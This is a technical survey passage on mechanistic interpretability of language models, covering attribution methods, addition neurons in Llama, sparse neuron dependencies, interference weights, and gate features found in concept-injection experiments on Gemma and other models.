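Some of the evidence for separate roles comes from comparing a unit's total effect, measured by activation patching, with its direct effect on the logits, measured by path patching. Suppose restoring a unit raises the correct logit by 2. If only 0.2 of this comes directly from the unit's output, the ratio of direct to total effect is 0.1, and the unit works mainly through later units. If 1.8 comes directly, the ratio is 0.9, and the unit mainly writes the answer.

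For attention heads, Kantamneni and Tegmark combine this ratio with what the head's output represents. Their confidence that a head only supplies the numbers a and b is

> (1 − direct effect / total effect) × fit using a and b / fit using a, b and a + b

A head scores highly if it acts mainly through later units and its output can be described almost as well without the sum. Patching only 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads gives 84% of the effect of patching all of them. The MLPs and individual neurons are described in the same terms, as either building the sum or using it to produce the answer.

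The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't always a share. For the early layer in the invented example of the Hydra effect, it would be 10/3, and one minus the ratio would be negative. Compensation by later layers can therefore make a unit look more like an output unit than it is.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a helix for the sum describes the last token's state well in Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They attribute a competing account to Nikankin and colleagues, in which particular neurons implement many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Neuron 8409 looks like a rule about last digits on its own, and it encodes a position on a circle only together with the rest of its group.

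### Whether attribution methods find the 28 neurons

The 28 neurons offer a rare test for attribution methods, because researchers had identified them by other means. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, used them to test a new method. (Aryaman Arora was also the first author of the Llama studies of verb agreement and capitals.)

Matryoshka attribution learns a score for every unit by training on pairs of prompts. Each training step has four parts:

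1. Pick a random number k of units to keep.
2. Give each unit a weight α between 0 and 1, so that higher-scoring units get larger weights and all the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit's activation set to α × its computed value + (1 − α) × its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Adjust the scores to make the original answer more likely.

Because k changes at every step, the method has to learn one ranking that works for both small and large circuits. Each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after. With plain gradient descent, the expected result of the first step is a weighted form of integrated gradients, and later steps can improve on it. On a public benchmark for circuits made of connections between heads and MLPs, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the second-best method.

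Arora and colleagues tested several methods of ranking MLP neurons on the addition, months, weekdays and hours tasks. They measured *recall*, the share of the known layer-18 neurons among the k ranked highest. With suitable settings, Matryoshka attribution ranked the known neurons very highly and matched or beat integrated gradients. The other methods that learn which units to keep did no better than a random ranking.

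So did Matryoshka attribution itself with one setting changed. It was trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, ε. On the first step, a score with gradient g moves in proportion to

> g / (|g| + ε)

Suppose one neuron has a gradient of 0.001 and another has a gradient of 0.00001. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, both scores move by almost the same amount, even though the first neuron matters a hundred times more. With an ε of 0.01, the first score moves about 91 times as far as the second. Recall was high with the larger ε but at chance with the usual one. So a search can fail to find known neurons because of an optimiser setting, not because the general approach is wrong.

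Recall varied much more between tasks when training replaced activations with zeros instead of counterfactual values. On the months task, the version with Adam still found the known neurons, but the version with plain gradient descent did not.

The list of known neurons is an imperfect standard because it covers only one layer, depends on a threshold chosen by eye, and probably omits neurons for large numbers. High recall shows that a method finds the neurons on this list, but not that the other neurons it ranks highly are correct.

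### What reuse means for a path about months

A researcher who studied only the months questions might draw a path from August through 16 neurons in layer 18 to February, and wrongly label them "month neurons". The write scores for months point to these 16, and zeroing the larger group that contains them lowers accuracy on months from 81% to 37%. But zeroing that group also lowers accuracy on weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

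Ablating these neurons can't show a pathway specific to months, because zeroing them removes a step that all four tasks depend on, much as O1 and O2 both depended on M in the five-neuron network. Running the same ablation on other tasks reveals the sharing, but doesn't identify the parts that are used only for months.

Those parts would have to be elsewhere. Something turns "August" into 8 and something else turns 14 into February, but Feucht and colleagues did not trace either conversion. To look for the second conversion, one could cut the connections from the 28 neurons to one later neuron at a time, on months prompts and on matching sums. If cutting a later neuron's connections affects "February" but not "14", that neuron would be a candidate for the months pathway, although the signal would still reach it through the shared neurons.

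The sharing may begin before layer 18. Arora and colleagues found that head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16 ranked highly for months, addition and subtraction. Feucht and colleagues found that the offset reaches the last token at layer 15, so these heads may carry the numbers to be added. Neither study tested whether these heads feed the 28 neurons.

Reuse also limits which errors one can fix by editing these neurons. When Llama gets a month wrong, it has often computed the right sum first, so changing the addition neurons would leave many of those errors in place and could break sums that the model now gets right. The neurons may also have uses that the study didn't test, such as counting backwards ("four months before July") or finding how far apart two dates are.

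## Tracing backwards from one chosen neuron

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not trace which earlier units activate each one. One could pick a single neuron, such as neuron 8409 in layer 18, and trace backwards from its activation instead of from an output token. The 18 layers below it contain 258,048 neurons that can contribute to its input. Tracing backwards is practical only if a small fraction of them accounts for most of the chosen neuron's activation.

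### How many sources a neuron needs

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) measured this for every MLP neuron in five small models: four sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A source could be an earlier neuron or a single number from an attention layer's output, taken just before the layer writes to the residual stream. Each of these numbers multiplies its own fixed vector, as a neuron's activation does.

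They scored every pair of source and target by how much the source's direct contribution to the target's input varies across ordinary text:

> score = (written vector · reading vector)² × variance of the source's activation

Activation here means the value after division by the normalisation divisor. A source scores highly if its activation varies a lot and its vector points along, or opposite to, the direction the target reads. A constant contribution scores zero, because replacing it with its average changes nothing.

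For each target neuron, the researchers kept the highest-scoring sources and the embeddings, replaced every other source's activation with its average, and recalculated the target's input, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then measured how closely the new input followed the original, and how well it separated tokens on which the target is active from those on which it isn't. The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random active token gets a higher recalculated input than a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

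Both measures were consistently high when each neuron kept 10% of its sources. At 5%, AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. The first layer needed only 1%, because its neurons depend mainly on the embeddings. Random selection was much worse. In each model's middle layer, keeping a random 25% of the sources gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 43,008 possible sources, so even 5% is about 2,150. In the largest GPT-2, 5% is almost 19,000. Fewer of them matter on any one text, since most neurons are inactive most of the time. Knittel and Pfister calculate that if 5% of neurons are active and a target keeps 10% of its sources, only about 0.5% of all earlier neurons contribute. To check this, they also removed all but the strongest 5% or 15% of earlier activations, and the results barely changed. The 0.5% figure may be too low, because the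 score favours sources that vary a lot, and these may be active more often than average.

These counts are much higher than the roughly 200 neurons that were enough for verb agreement in Llama. That circuit only had to preserve the differences between a few types of sentence, whereas these sources have to reproduce a neuron's behavior on all kinds of text.

Averaging over many texts can also hide a source that matters on a particular prompt. Suppose one source adds 3 to the target's input on one token in 10,000, and another adds or subtracts 0.1 on every token. Their variances are about 0.0009 and 0.01, so ranking by variance puts the second far higher, even though the first may be what activates the target when the text mentions Dallas.

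### Masking every neuron at once

Knittel and Pfister also applied every neuron's selection in all layers at once, so that errors in early layers affected later ones. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which rises as the model's predictions get worse.

Dropping the lowest-scoring 25% of each neuron's sources barely changed the perplexity, but dropping a random 25% raised it noticeably. The researchers also compared their method with ranking sources only by how much their activations vary, which gives every target the same ranking. Choosing sources separately for each target worked better until the selections became too small. This advantage shrank when neurons kept between 10% and 5% of their sources in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen. The test was harder for Qwen because its neurons are gated, and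 this test masked the sources of both their gate and up inputs. The single-neuron tests had reproduced only the gate inputs.

The masks affected only what MLP neurons read. Attention heads and the unembedding matrix still received the whole residual stream, so a small change in perplexity doesn't mean the model could run on the selected connections alone. The tests show that the selected sources are enough, but some of them may be unnecessary, and some discarded sources may carry the same information.

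The paper reports that the layers just before the target usually supply the most sources, and that in GPT-2 some layers in the upper half supply sources to many later layers. It doesn't measure whether the same sources recur across targets, but the shared ranking's weaker results suggest that different targets need partly different sources.

Still, the selections imply that many neurons share the same sources. If every neuron in GPT-2 Small keeps 10% of its sources, the model keeps about 81 million connections, an average of about 1,900 targets for each of the 43,008 possible sources. A neuron can therefore depend on a small fraction of the earlier units while each of those units also feeds many other neurons. The average doesn't show whether this sharing is spread evenly or concentrated in a few widely used units, but counting how often the method selects each unit would.

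### Reading connections from the weights alone

In three of the four GPT-2 models, ranking sources by their weights alone worked almost as well as ranking them by the full score. One might therefore skip the sample texts and read the connections directly from the weights. Researchers call the dot product of one unit's written vector with another unit's reading vector a *virtual weight*. It is the part of the direct contribution formula that stays the same on every text.

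The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are units writing to it, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. As a result, two unrelated units can have a large virtual weight between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a virtual weight *interference* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

To measure interference, the Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and listed all the virtual weights that connect tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

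The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other parts of the model reliably override its effect.

The researchers measured each weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, it is

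> effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of (source activation)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. Suppose that the source activation is always 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. The second weight is a third of the size but almost 300 times as effective, because it affects a token that the model might actually choose.

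*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight. It measures more directly whether a weight is useful, but often takes a lot of compute. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second. More generally, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. But the largest weights are not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters, and these were helpful.

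Effectiveness was a better guide than size. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective ones were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss from 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half the weights had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. They doubt that a better way of ranking these weights would produce a much sparser model, and suggest looking for different units instead.

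These results are compatible with the success of weights alone in GPT-2, because Knittel and Pfister measured how well the sources reproduce a neuron's input, and interference is part of that input even if it is useless to the model. They also kept thousands of sources per neuron, so a few idle ones near the top of the ranking would hardly matter. Such neurons could matter a great deal to someone tracing a path through the five largest weights. In the earlier test of GPT-2's induction heads, for example, the 100 neurons with the strongest weight coupling to those heads had almost no effect.

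The Anthropic model has only one MLP, so none of its virtual weights connects one MLP neuron or feature to another. Anthropic had earlier found many weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between pairs of features that were never active together in millions of tokens. This is consistent with interference between features, but the researchers did not measure how those weights affect the loss.

### Neurons that strengthen or erase what they read

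Even a weight that matters describes only the direct connection between two neurons, and neurons between them may change the signal. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron an *enrichment* neuron if it writes along a direction that it reads, and a *depletion* neuron if it writes in the opposite direction. In OLMo-7B, for example, neuron 4737 in layer 28 detects that "review" is a likely next token and makes it more likely.

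In gated models, the strengthening often depends on a condition. In Llama 3.2 3B, over 80% of the neurons that write substantially along or against a direction they read are *conditional enrichment* neurons. They strengthen the direction their up vector reads, but their gate vector points in a different direction, so something else in the residual stream can determine whether they do so.

An invented example shows why this matters for a pairwise reading. A source neuron adds 4 units of some direction to the stream, and a target neuron several layers later reads that direction. Between them is a neuron that reads and changes the same direction:

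| Neuron in between | What it adds | Target's input | Drop in the input when the source is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Strengthening | +2 | 6 | 6 |
| Erasing | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The virtual weight between source and target and the direct contribution of 4 are the same in every row. But with an erasing neuron in between, removing the source lowers the target's input by only 1, because the erasing neuron also turns off. If that neuron's gate is open on some texts and closed on others, the source's influence varies from text to text even when the source's activation stays the same.

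Gerstner and Schütze did not test pairs of neurons in this way. They classified neurons from the weights alone and left ablation for later work. The example is inferred from what their neurons read and write, and how often it happens is unknown. The labels can also be misleading about individual neurons. In layer 29 of OLMo-7B, a conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" where a phrase such as "these days" would fit, because it removes a signal against "these".

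Cancellation also causes problems for scores based on variance. Suppose the source in the table is active on half of all tokens. Its contribution then has a variance of 4 and the erasing neuron's has a variance of 2.25, but their sum has a variance of only 0.25. Both rank highly as sources, although their combined effect on the target is small. If the cutoff keeps the source and replaces the erasing neuron with its average of −1.5, the target receives 2.5 or −1.5 instead of 1 or 0.

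Turner and colleagues found a real case of cancellation. One feature in their model is active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and this input almost exactly cancels the first. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

### Dividing a neuron's output among its sources

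Following a signal through several layers requires deciding how much of an intermediate neuron's output to credit to each of its sources. RelP does this with gradients in a simplified model. Two other methods divide the activations instead, one working forwards and the other backwards.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the residual stream into parts, such as one for each input token, and carry every part forward separately. They keep the attention patterns, normalisation divisors and neuron activations from the normal run. If source m adds a_m to a neuron's input, its share of what the neuron writes is

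> share of m = e^(a_m) / (sum of e^a over all sources)

The shares add up to 1, so the parts add up to the real residual stream. To trace a unit, one takes the dot product of each part with the direction the unit reads. For example, Hong and colleagues traced a learned feature for climate change in Llama 3.1 8B. Its activation on the word "change" was 15.7. The preceding word "climate" contributed 16.5, "change" itself contributed 0.6, and some other words made negative contributions.

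UNPACK, a method from *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), traces backwards from a logit or any chosen component. It divides the credit for that target among its sources in proportion to what each adds to the target's input, then divides each source's credit in the same way until all the credit reaches the input tokens. At attention heads, UNPACK also gives credit to the units that determine where the head attends. DePass leaves these out because it holds the attention pattern fixed.

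O1 in the five-neuron network shows how the two rules differ. O1 receives 2 from M and 1 from G, and its activation is 2:

| | M | G |
|---|---|---|
| Credit under the DePass rule | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Credit in proportion to input | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Drop in O1 when the connection is cut | 2 | 1 |

Both rules divide all of O1's activation, so a correct total doesn't show that either division is right. Hong and colleagues say their rule began as a heuristic, and they defend it by its results. In Llama 2 7B, removing the highest-scoring 10% of the prompt's tokens lowered the answer's probability by 81%, compared with 65% and 59% under two linear rules. Silencing the neurons that DePass ranked highest also lowered accuracy more than silencing neurons chosen by their activations or by a simple gradient estimate.

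The exponential rule gives every source a positive share, even one that lowers the neuron's activation or one that contributes nothing, because e⁰ is 1. If O1 had 1,000 more sources that added nothing to its input, M's share would fall from 73% to under 1%. The sources would stay in the same order, but the sizes of their shares would mean little. This is less of a problem with a few input tokens than with thousands of individual neurons.

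Dividing credit in proportion to the input works badly when contributions cancel. In the example with the erasing neuron, the two contributions are 4 and −3, which sum to 1, so the shares are 400% and −300%. Repeating this over many layers can make the credits enormous. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here it divides by 5.6 instead of 1, which gives shares of 71% and −54%. These no longer add up to 100%, so some of the credit disappears.

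Chen and colleagues tested their method, UNPACK, on the task of naming the person who receives something. An earlier study had mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Starting from a head in this circuit, UNPACK ranked the expected earlier heads among that head's 100 strongest sources in at least 95% of cases, usually in the top three. But the ranking covered only attention heads after the first layer, and only the type of input that the earlier study had identified. Without these restrictions, MLPs and early heads receive a lot of credit just because so many paths run through them.

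The method has not been tested on other tasks. Its paths also run through whole MLPs. UNPACK divides credit among the neurons inside each MLP but then combines it again, so the result doesn't show which neurons were intermediates. A version that kept the neurons separate would have far more paths, and UNPACK already drops the weakest ones because the number of paths grows so fast.

### Whether a source switched the neuron on

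Both methods divide the neuron's existing activation among its sources, and neither recalculates what the activation would be without a given source. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(P + Q − 4), with P = 3 and Q = 2, its activation is 1. A proportional division assigns 0.6 to P and 0.4 to Q, but removing either one would reduce the activation to 0.

Suppose a third source, R, subtracts 5. The neuron's input is −4, so its activation is 0 and there is no activation to divide among the sources. R gets no credit, even though the neuron would be active without it. A trace that starts from the active neurons on a text will therefore miss the units that kept other neurons inactive.

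For direct connections, this is easy to correct. Turner and colleagues subtract a source's contribution from the input and apply the nonlinearity again:

> effect = f(input) − f(input − contribution)

This gives effects of 1 for P and 1 for Q in the first case, and −1 for R in the second. The calculation needs no new run of the model if the normalisation divisor stays fixed, but if a source also acts through other neurons, one has to rerun the layers in between. The effects no longer add up to the activation, for the same reason that the cuts in the five-neuron network didn't.

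The feature for line breaks in code depends on this kind of suppression. Attention gives it about the same input from the surrounding code whether the current token is a line break or other whitespace. The feature stays off on other whitespace because those tokens have strong negative weights to it. A method that held activations fixed would give these weights no credit on the tokens where they keep the feature off.

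## Gates: units that switch later units on or off

In Turner and colleagues' small model, whitespace tokens keep the line-break feature inactive even when its other inputs would activate it. Some units in larger models seem to suppress a whole class of answers in a similar way. The model gives its default answer while these units are active, and a different one only when something turns them off. The most detailed account of such units comes from a task in which a model answers questions about changes to its own activations.

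### Asking a model about an injected concept

Macar and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer chat model from Google. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, they ran the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at layer 37, and subtracted its average over 100 unrelated words. They then added four times this vector to the stream at the same layer while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. Another language model judged whether the answer was a coherent yes.

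The model answered yes in about 38% of trials with an injection, averaged over 500 concepts, and never in trials without one. The rate was 100% for garlic and 97% for trees, but 0% for silk and monuments.

To find where the answer came from, the researchers replaced each MLP's output, one layer at a time, with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP, a little over 70% of the way up the stack, had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they copied a component's output from a run with an injection into a run without one, and only this MLP clearly raised detection. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

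### Features that promote "No"

The researchers then examined the MLPs with public transcoders that have about 262,000 features per layer. They used the logit lens to score each feature by its direct contribution to the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". As candidate gates, they chose the 200 features with the most negative scores, which push hardest towards "No". The top-ranked one, feature 9959 in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to words that come before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". On the injection task, it is most active when nothing is injected, and its activation falls as the injected vector gets larger.

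The main test of these features sets each one to the value it has on the same prompt without an injection. The paper calls this ablation, but a gate feature's value is high without an injection, so the test turns the gate back on. Doing this to the top-ranked gates lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The reverse test set the gates to their low values from injection runs, without injecting anything, and the model then claimed to detect something in up to 25.1% of trials. Turning off the gates is therefore enough to make the model falsely report an injection in some trials, but less often than it reports a real one.

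The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect on the answer in either test, even though their logit lens scores were strongly positive and the injection activated some of them.

The gates also matter much less for naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had noticed something, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates back on. Most of the information about *which* concept was injected must therefore reach the output by other routes.

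### From many evidence carriers to a few gates

Feature 9959 becomes less active whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it. If the feature read the injected vector directly, its input would steadily rise or steadily fall as the injection went from strongly negative to strongly positive, so it could not peak in the middle. Something between the injection and the gate must therefore treat the two directions separately.

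Two intermediate units are enough to do this. Suppose that s is the size of the injection, with a minus sign for subtraction:

> P = ReLU(s), N = ReLU(−s), gate = ReLU(10 − 2P − 2N)

The gate is 10 when s is 0, and 4 when s is 3 or −3. P responds to one direction and N to the other, and both suppress the gate.

Macar and colleagues call intermediates of this kind *evidence carriers*. They looked for features that met four conditions:

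- The feature becomes more active as the injection gets stronger.
- Its activation correlates with whether the model reports an injection.
- Its activation also correlates with whether the model names the right concept.
- Its written vector points against the direction that a top gate reads.

They ranked the features by multiplying the first two correlations. About 441,000 features qualified, or 7% of the transcoder features from layer 38 to the last layer. These carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, whereas the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific, such as one for geological terms that is active when the concept is granite. Others respond to several concepts, such as one for informal interjections that is active for bread, trees, monuments and constellations.

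To test the link to the gate, the researchers reset the carriers to the values they have without an injection and measured feature 9959. Its activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. The researchers had selected carriers whose vectors point against the gate, which partly guaranteed a rise. But resetting features with weak links to the gate barely changed its activation, so the rise isn't just a result of disturbing many features at once. Two other gates responded in the same way. Some carriers fed more than one gate, which makes them shared intermediates.

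The carriers' effect on the answer is spread very thinly:

| Features | Number | Detection after returning them to their values without an injection | Detection after copying them into a run without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | up to 200 | 39.5% → 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers | about 441,000 | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% |

Dividing each drop in the third column by the number of features gives about 0.15 percentage points per gate and 0.00006 per carrier. The effects of individual features don't really add up this simply, but the averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which is why testing carriers one at a time would find almost nothing.

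The carriers matter together, even if removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose 100 carriers each lower a gate by 0.08, from 10 to 2 in total, and the model answers "No" when the gate is above 5 and "Yes" otherwise. Removing one carrier raises the gate only to 2.08, so the answer stays "Yes", but removing any 38 raises it to 5.04 and changes the answer to "No". There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose those 38, and there is no reason to call any one of these sets the path.

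The gates have much larger individual effects, but they don't identify a path either. Turning them back on blocks the signal regardless of which carriers it came through, so it can't show which ones transmitted it on a particular trial. There are also several gates, and the experiment doesn't show that any one of them is necessary.

### Tracing the injection through the features

The researchers also wanted a score for features that both respond to the injection and affect the answer. Their *steering attribution* multiplies two slopes:

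> steering attribution = change in the feature per unit of injection × change in the output per unit of the feature

A feature scores zero if the injection leaves it unchanged or if it has no influence. To account for nonlinearity, the researchers average over injection strengths, as in integrated gradients. They sum the scores one layer at a time, including the transcoder's or autoencoder's error. The whole signal passes through each layer once, so the sum gives the total effect without the double counting that occurred in the five-neuron network.

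In the resulting graph for "bread", feature 9959 is one of the most important nodes. The researchers also trained a single vector to improve detection and added it at layer 29, which raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points. With the vector added, feature 9959 was suppressed, and more of the effect ran through features in layers 58 to 61. The same thing happened for all 28 concepts they checked. A path through this gate therefore describes the model under one set of conditions, and a fairly small change can shift much of the signal to other features.

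The version of Gemma before chat training seems to lack the mechanism. It was no more likely to report a detection with an injection than without one, no single MLP stood out, and the gates responded much less to the injection. The comparison of gates used transcoders trained on the chat model, which may fit the earlier version less well, but the comparison of whole MLPs doesn't have this problem. OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with public checkpoints from several training stages, reported detections more often with an injection than without one only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

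### What changes when the units are transcoder features

Gates and carriers are transcoder features, and Gemma itself doesn't contain them as separate units. To change a feature, the researchers left the real MLP running and added a vector to its output:

> added vector = (target activation − current activation) × feature's written vector

The real model's later layers then recomputed their outputs. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a certain direction in an MLP's output affects the answer, but weaker evidence that Gemma computes the output's value along that direction the way the feature does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, in general, a transcoder can predict a network's outputs accurately while using a different internal mechanism.

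How much this matters depends on the feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, neuron features make up 37.1% of the transcoder's features but 82.8% of feature activations. A frequently active gate in layer 45 or above therefore has a good chance of matching a real neuron, although Macar and colleagues did not test this. If it does, the neuron may also match a second feature when its activation has the opposite sign, so zeroing the neuron would not be the same as changing the feature.

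The list of carriers is less certain. Neuron features are rare in early layers and become common only from about the middle layers onward. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 256,000 features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points, only about 20,400 features had a close match in another training run, and most of those were neuron features. The same pattern may not hold for the transcoders used on the 27B model, but retraining them could well produce a different list of carriers. The 441,000 are transcoder features, not neurons, so that number also depends on how many features the transcoders have.

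### A gating test with attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, looked for gates among attention heads, which are part of the model, so they didn't need transcoders. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with one that needs no judge. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and they read its choice from the logits. Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B chose the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

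The researchers trained a mask to find 32 heads in the middle layers that together had the largest effect on whether the model gave a position. They call these *gate heads*. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. They trained a separate mask to select heads for the opposite experiment, which made the model report positions when nothing was injected. In one later layer of each model, they also found one or two *router heads* that help determine which position the model reports.

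They then set the two groups' outputs independently. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the model reported positions less often, even if the router heads still supplied a position.

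This comes closer to testing gating than changing the gate heads alone does, because it shows that the router heads' influence depends on the state of the gate heads. The gate heads can't have worked only by turning off the router heads, since the researchers had fixed the router heads' outputs. They may have affected later units that read both signals, or only raised the logit for "none" above the logit for every position, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

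Zou and colleagues found important heads on this task, but Macar and colleagues found no single important head on theirs. The models and tasks differ, and a group of 32 heads can have a large effect even if each head has little effect alone. The position task also requires more from attention, which has to carry the signal from one of ten tokens to the end of the prompt.

### Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small

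A unit can look like a gate without controlling anything. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, a single-author preprint, describes neuron 2123 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, which is active on 11.3% of tokens. Seven other neurons in the same layer are active on most tokens. Balogh calls them consensus neurons and counted how many were active at each of about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text:

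| Consensus neurons active | Share of tokens | How often neuron 2123 is active | Size of the MLP's output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

The MLP seems to have two modes. In the more common mode, the consensus neurons are active and the MLP changes the stream relatively little. In the other, they are mostly inactive, neuron 2123 is active, and the MLP matters more to the prediction.

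The pattern is unlikely to be a side effect of how often these neurons are active. Balogh tried 1,000 random groups of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. In the real group, the rare neuron's frequency varied by 94 percentage points with the number of active consensus neurons. In the random groups, the largest variation was 53.5 points. An untrained copy of GPT-2 didn't show the pattern.

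The interventions don't support the idea that neuron 2123 switches the MLP into its second mode, although these results suggest it. Setting the neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, however many consensus neurons were active. Forcing it on when the consensus neurons were active also made no measurable difference. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up on the same layer, calls the neuron "a diagnostic readout, not a causal gate".

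Most of this conclusion follows from the architecture alone. Neurons in the same layer can't feed each other, and layer 11 is GPT-2 Small's last, so neuron 2123 can't control any other neuron. Apart from slightly changing the final normalisation, zeroing it could only reveal its direct effect on the logits. The experiment shows that this direct effect is small too.

This is partly because other neurons do nearly the same thing. Balogh found four that are active on almost the same tokens as neuron 2123 and also promote common words such as "the" and "and". Zeroing all five raised perplexity by 0.2% overall. The increase was 2.4% when few consensus neurons were active, but perplexity fell by 0.4% when many were, so the average hides most of the effect. Self-repair can't explain the small numbers, because no later layer could compensate. Zeroing 20 neurons associated with the second mode raised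 perplexity by only 2.1%, compared with 16.9% for removing the whole MLP in the first paper.

The two papers also use different thresholds for counting neuron 2123 as active. Both give an activation rate of 11.3%, but the first counts activations above 0.1 and the second counts activations above 1.0. The first paper reports 6.2% for a threshold of 1.0, while the second reports 70.9% for a threshold of 0.1, although that figure also includes activations below −0.1. The papers don't reconcile these figures.

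Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but this is weak evidence that they lack a similar one. He tested the neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and neuron 2123 in one model does not correspond to neuron 2123 in another. In Medium he also tested layer 11, which is in the middle of that model's 24 layers. The follow-up predicts a similar pattern in the final MLP of larger models but doesn't test it.

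### How to test a claimed gate

A unit can activate strongly at the right moment without being a gate. The cases above suggest testing a candidate in three steps.

**1. Change the candidate and measure the later units.** First check that some later unit can read it, which already rules out neuron 2123. Then turn the candidate on and off and measure the later units' activations, not only the model's answer. It also helps to vary another input to the same later unit. Suppose that the other input adds 2 and the candidate adds 3. The last column has a threshold of 3:

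| Candidate | Other input | Later unit without a threshold | Later unit with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 2 | 0 |
| on | off | 3 | 0 |
| on | on | 5 | 2 |

Without the threshold, the other input adds 2 whether the candidate is on or off, so the candidate is an ordinary contributor. With the threshold, the other input has an effect only when the candidate is on. The candidate also has an effect only when the other input is on, so either could count as the gate for the other. If a gate suppresses later units, the other input has an effect only when the gate is off. Zou and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on gate and router heads, but they measured the model's answer instead of the later units.

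The second step is to separate the candidate's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later units. The later units receive the candidate's changed value, while the logits still receive its normal direct contribution. If the effect on the answer remains, it runs through later units. If it mostly disappears, the candidate is an output unit that promotes or opposes certain answers.

The gate features in Gemma need this step most, because Macar and colleagues chose them for their direct push towards "No". Feature 9959 has 16 layers above it, so it could also act through later units. Turning it back on changes its direct effect and any indirect effect at the same time.

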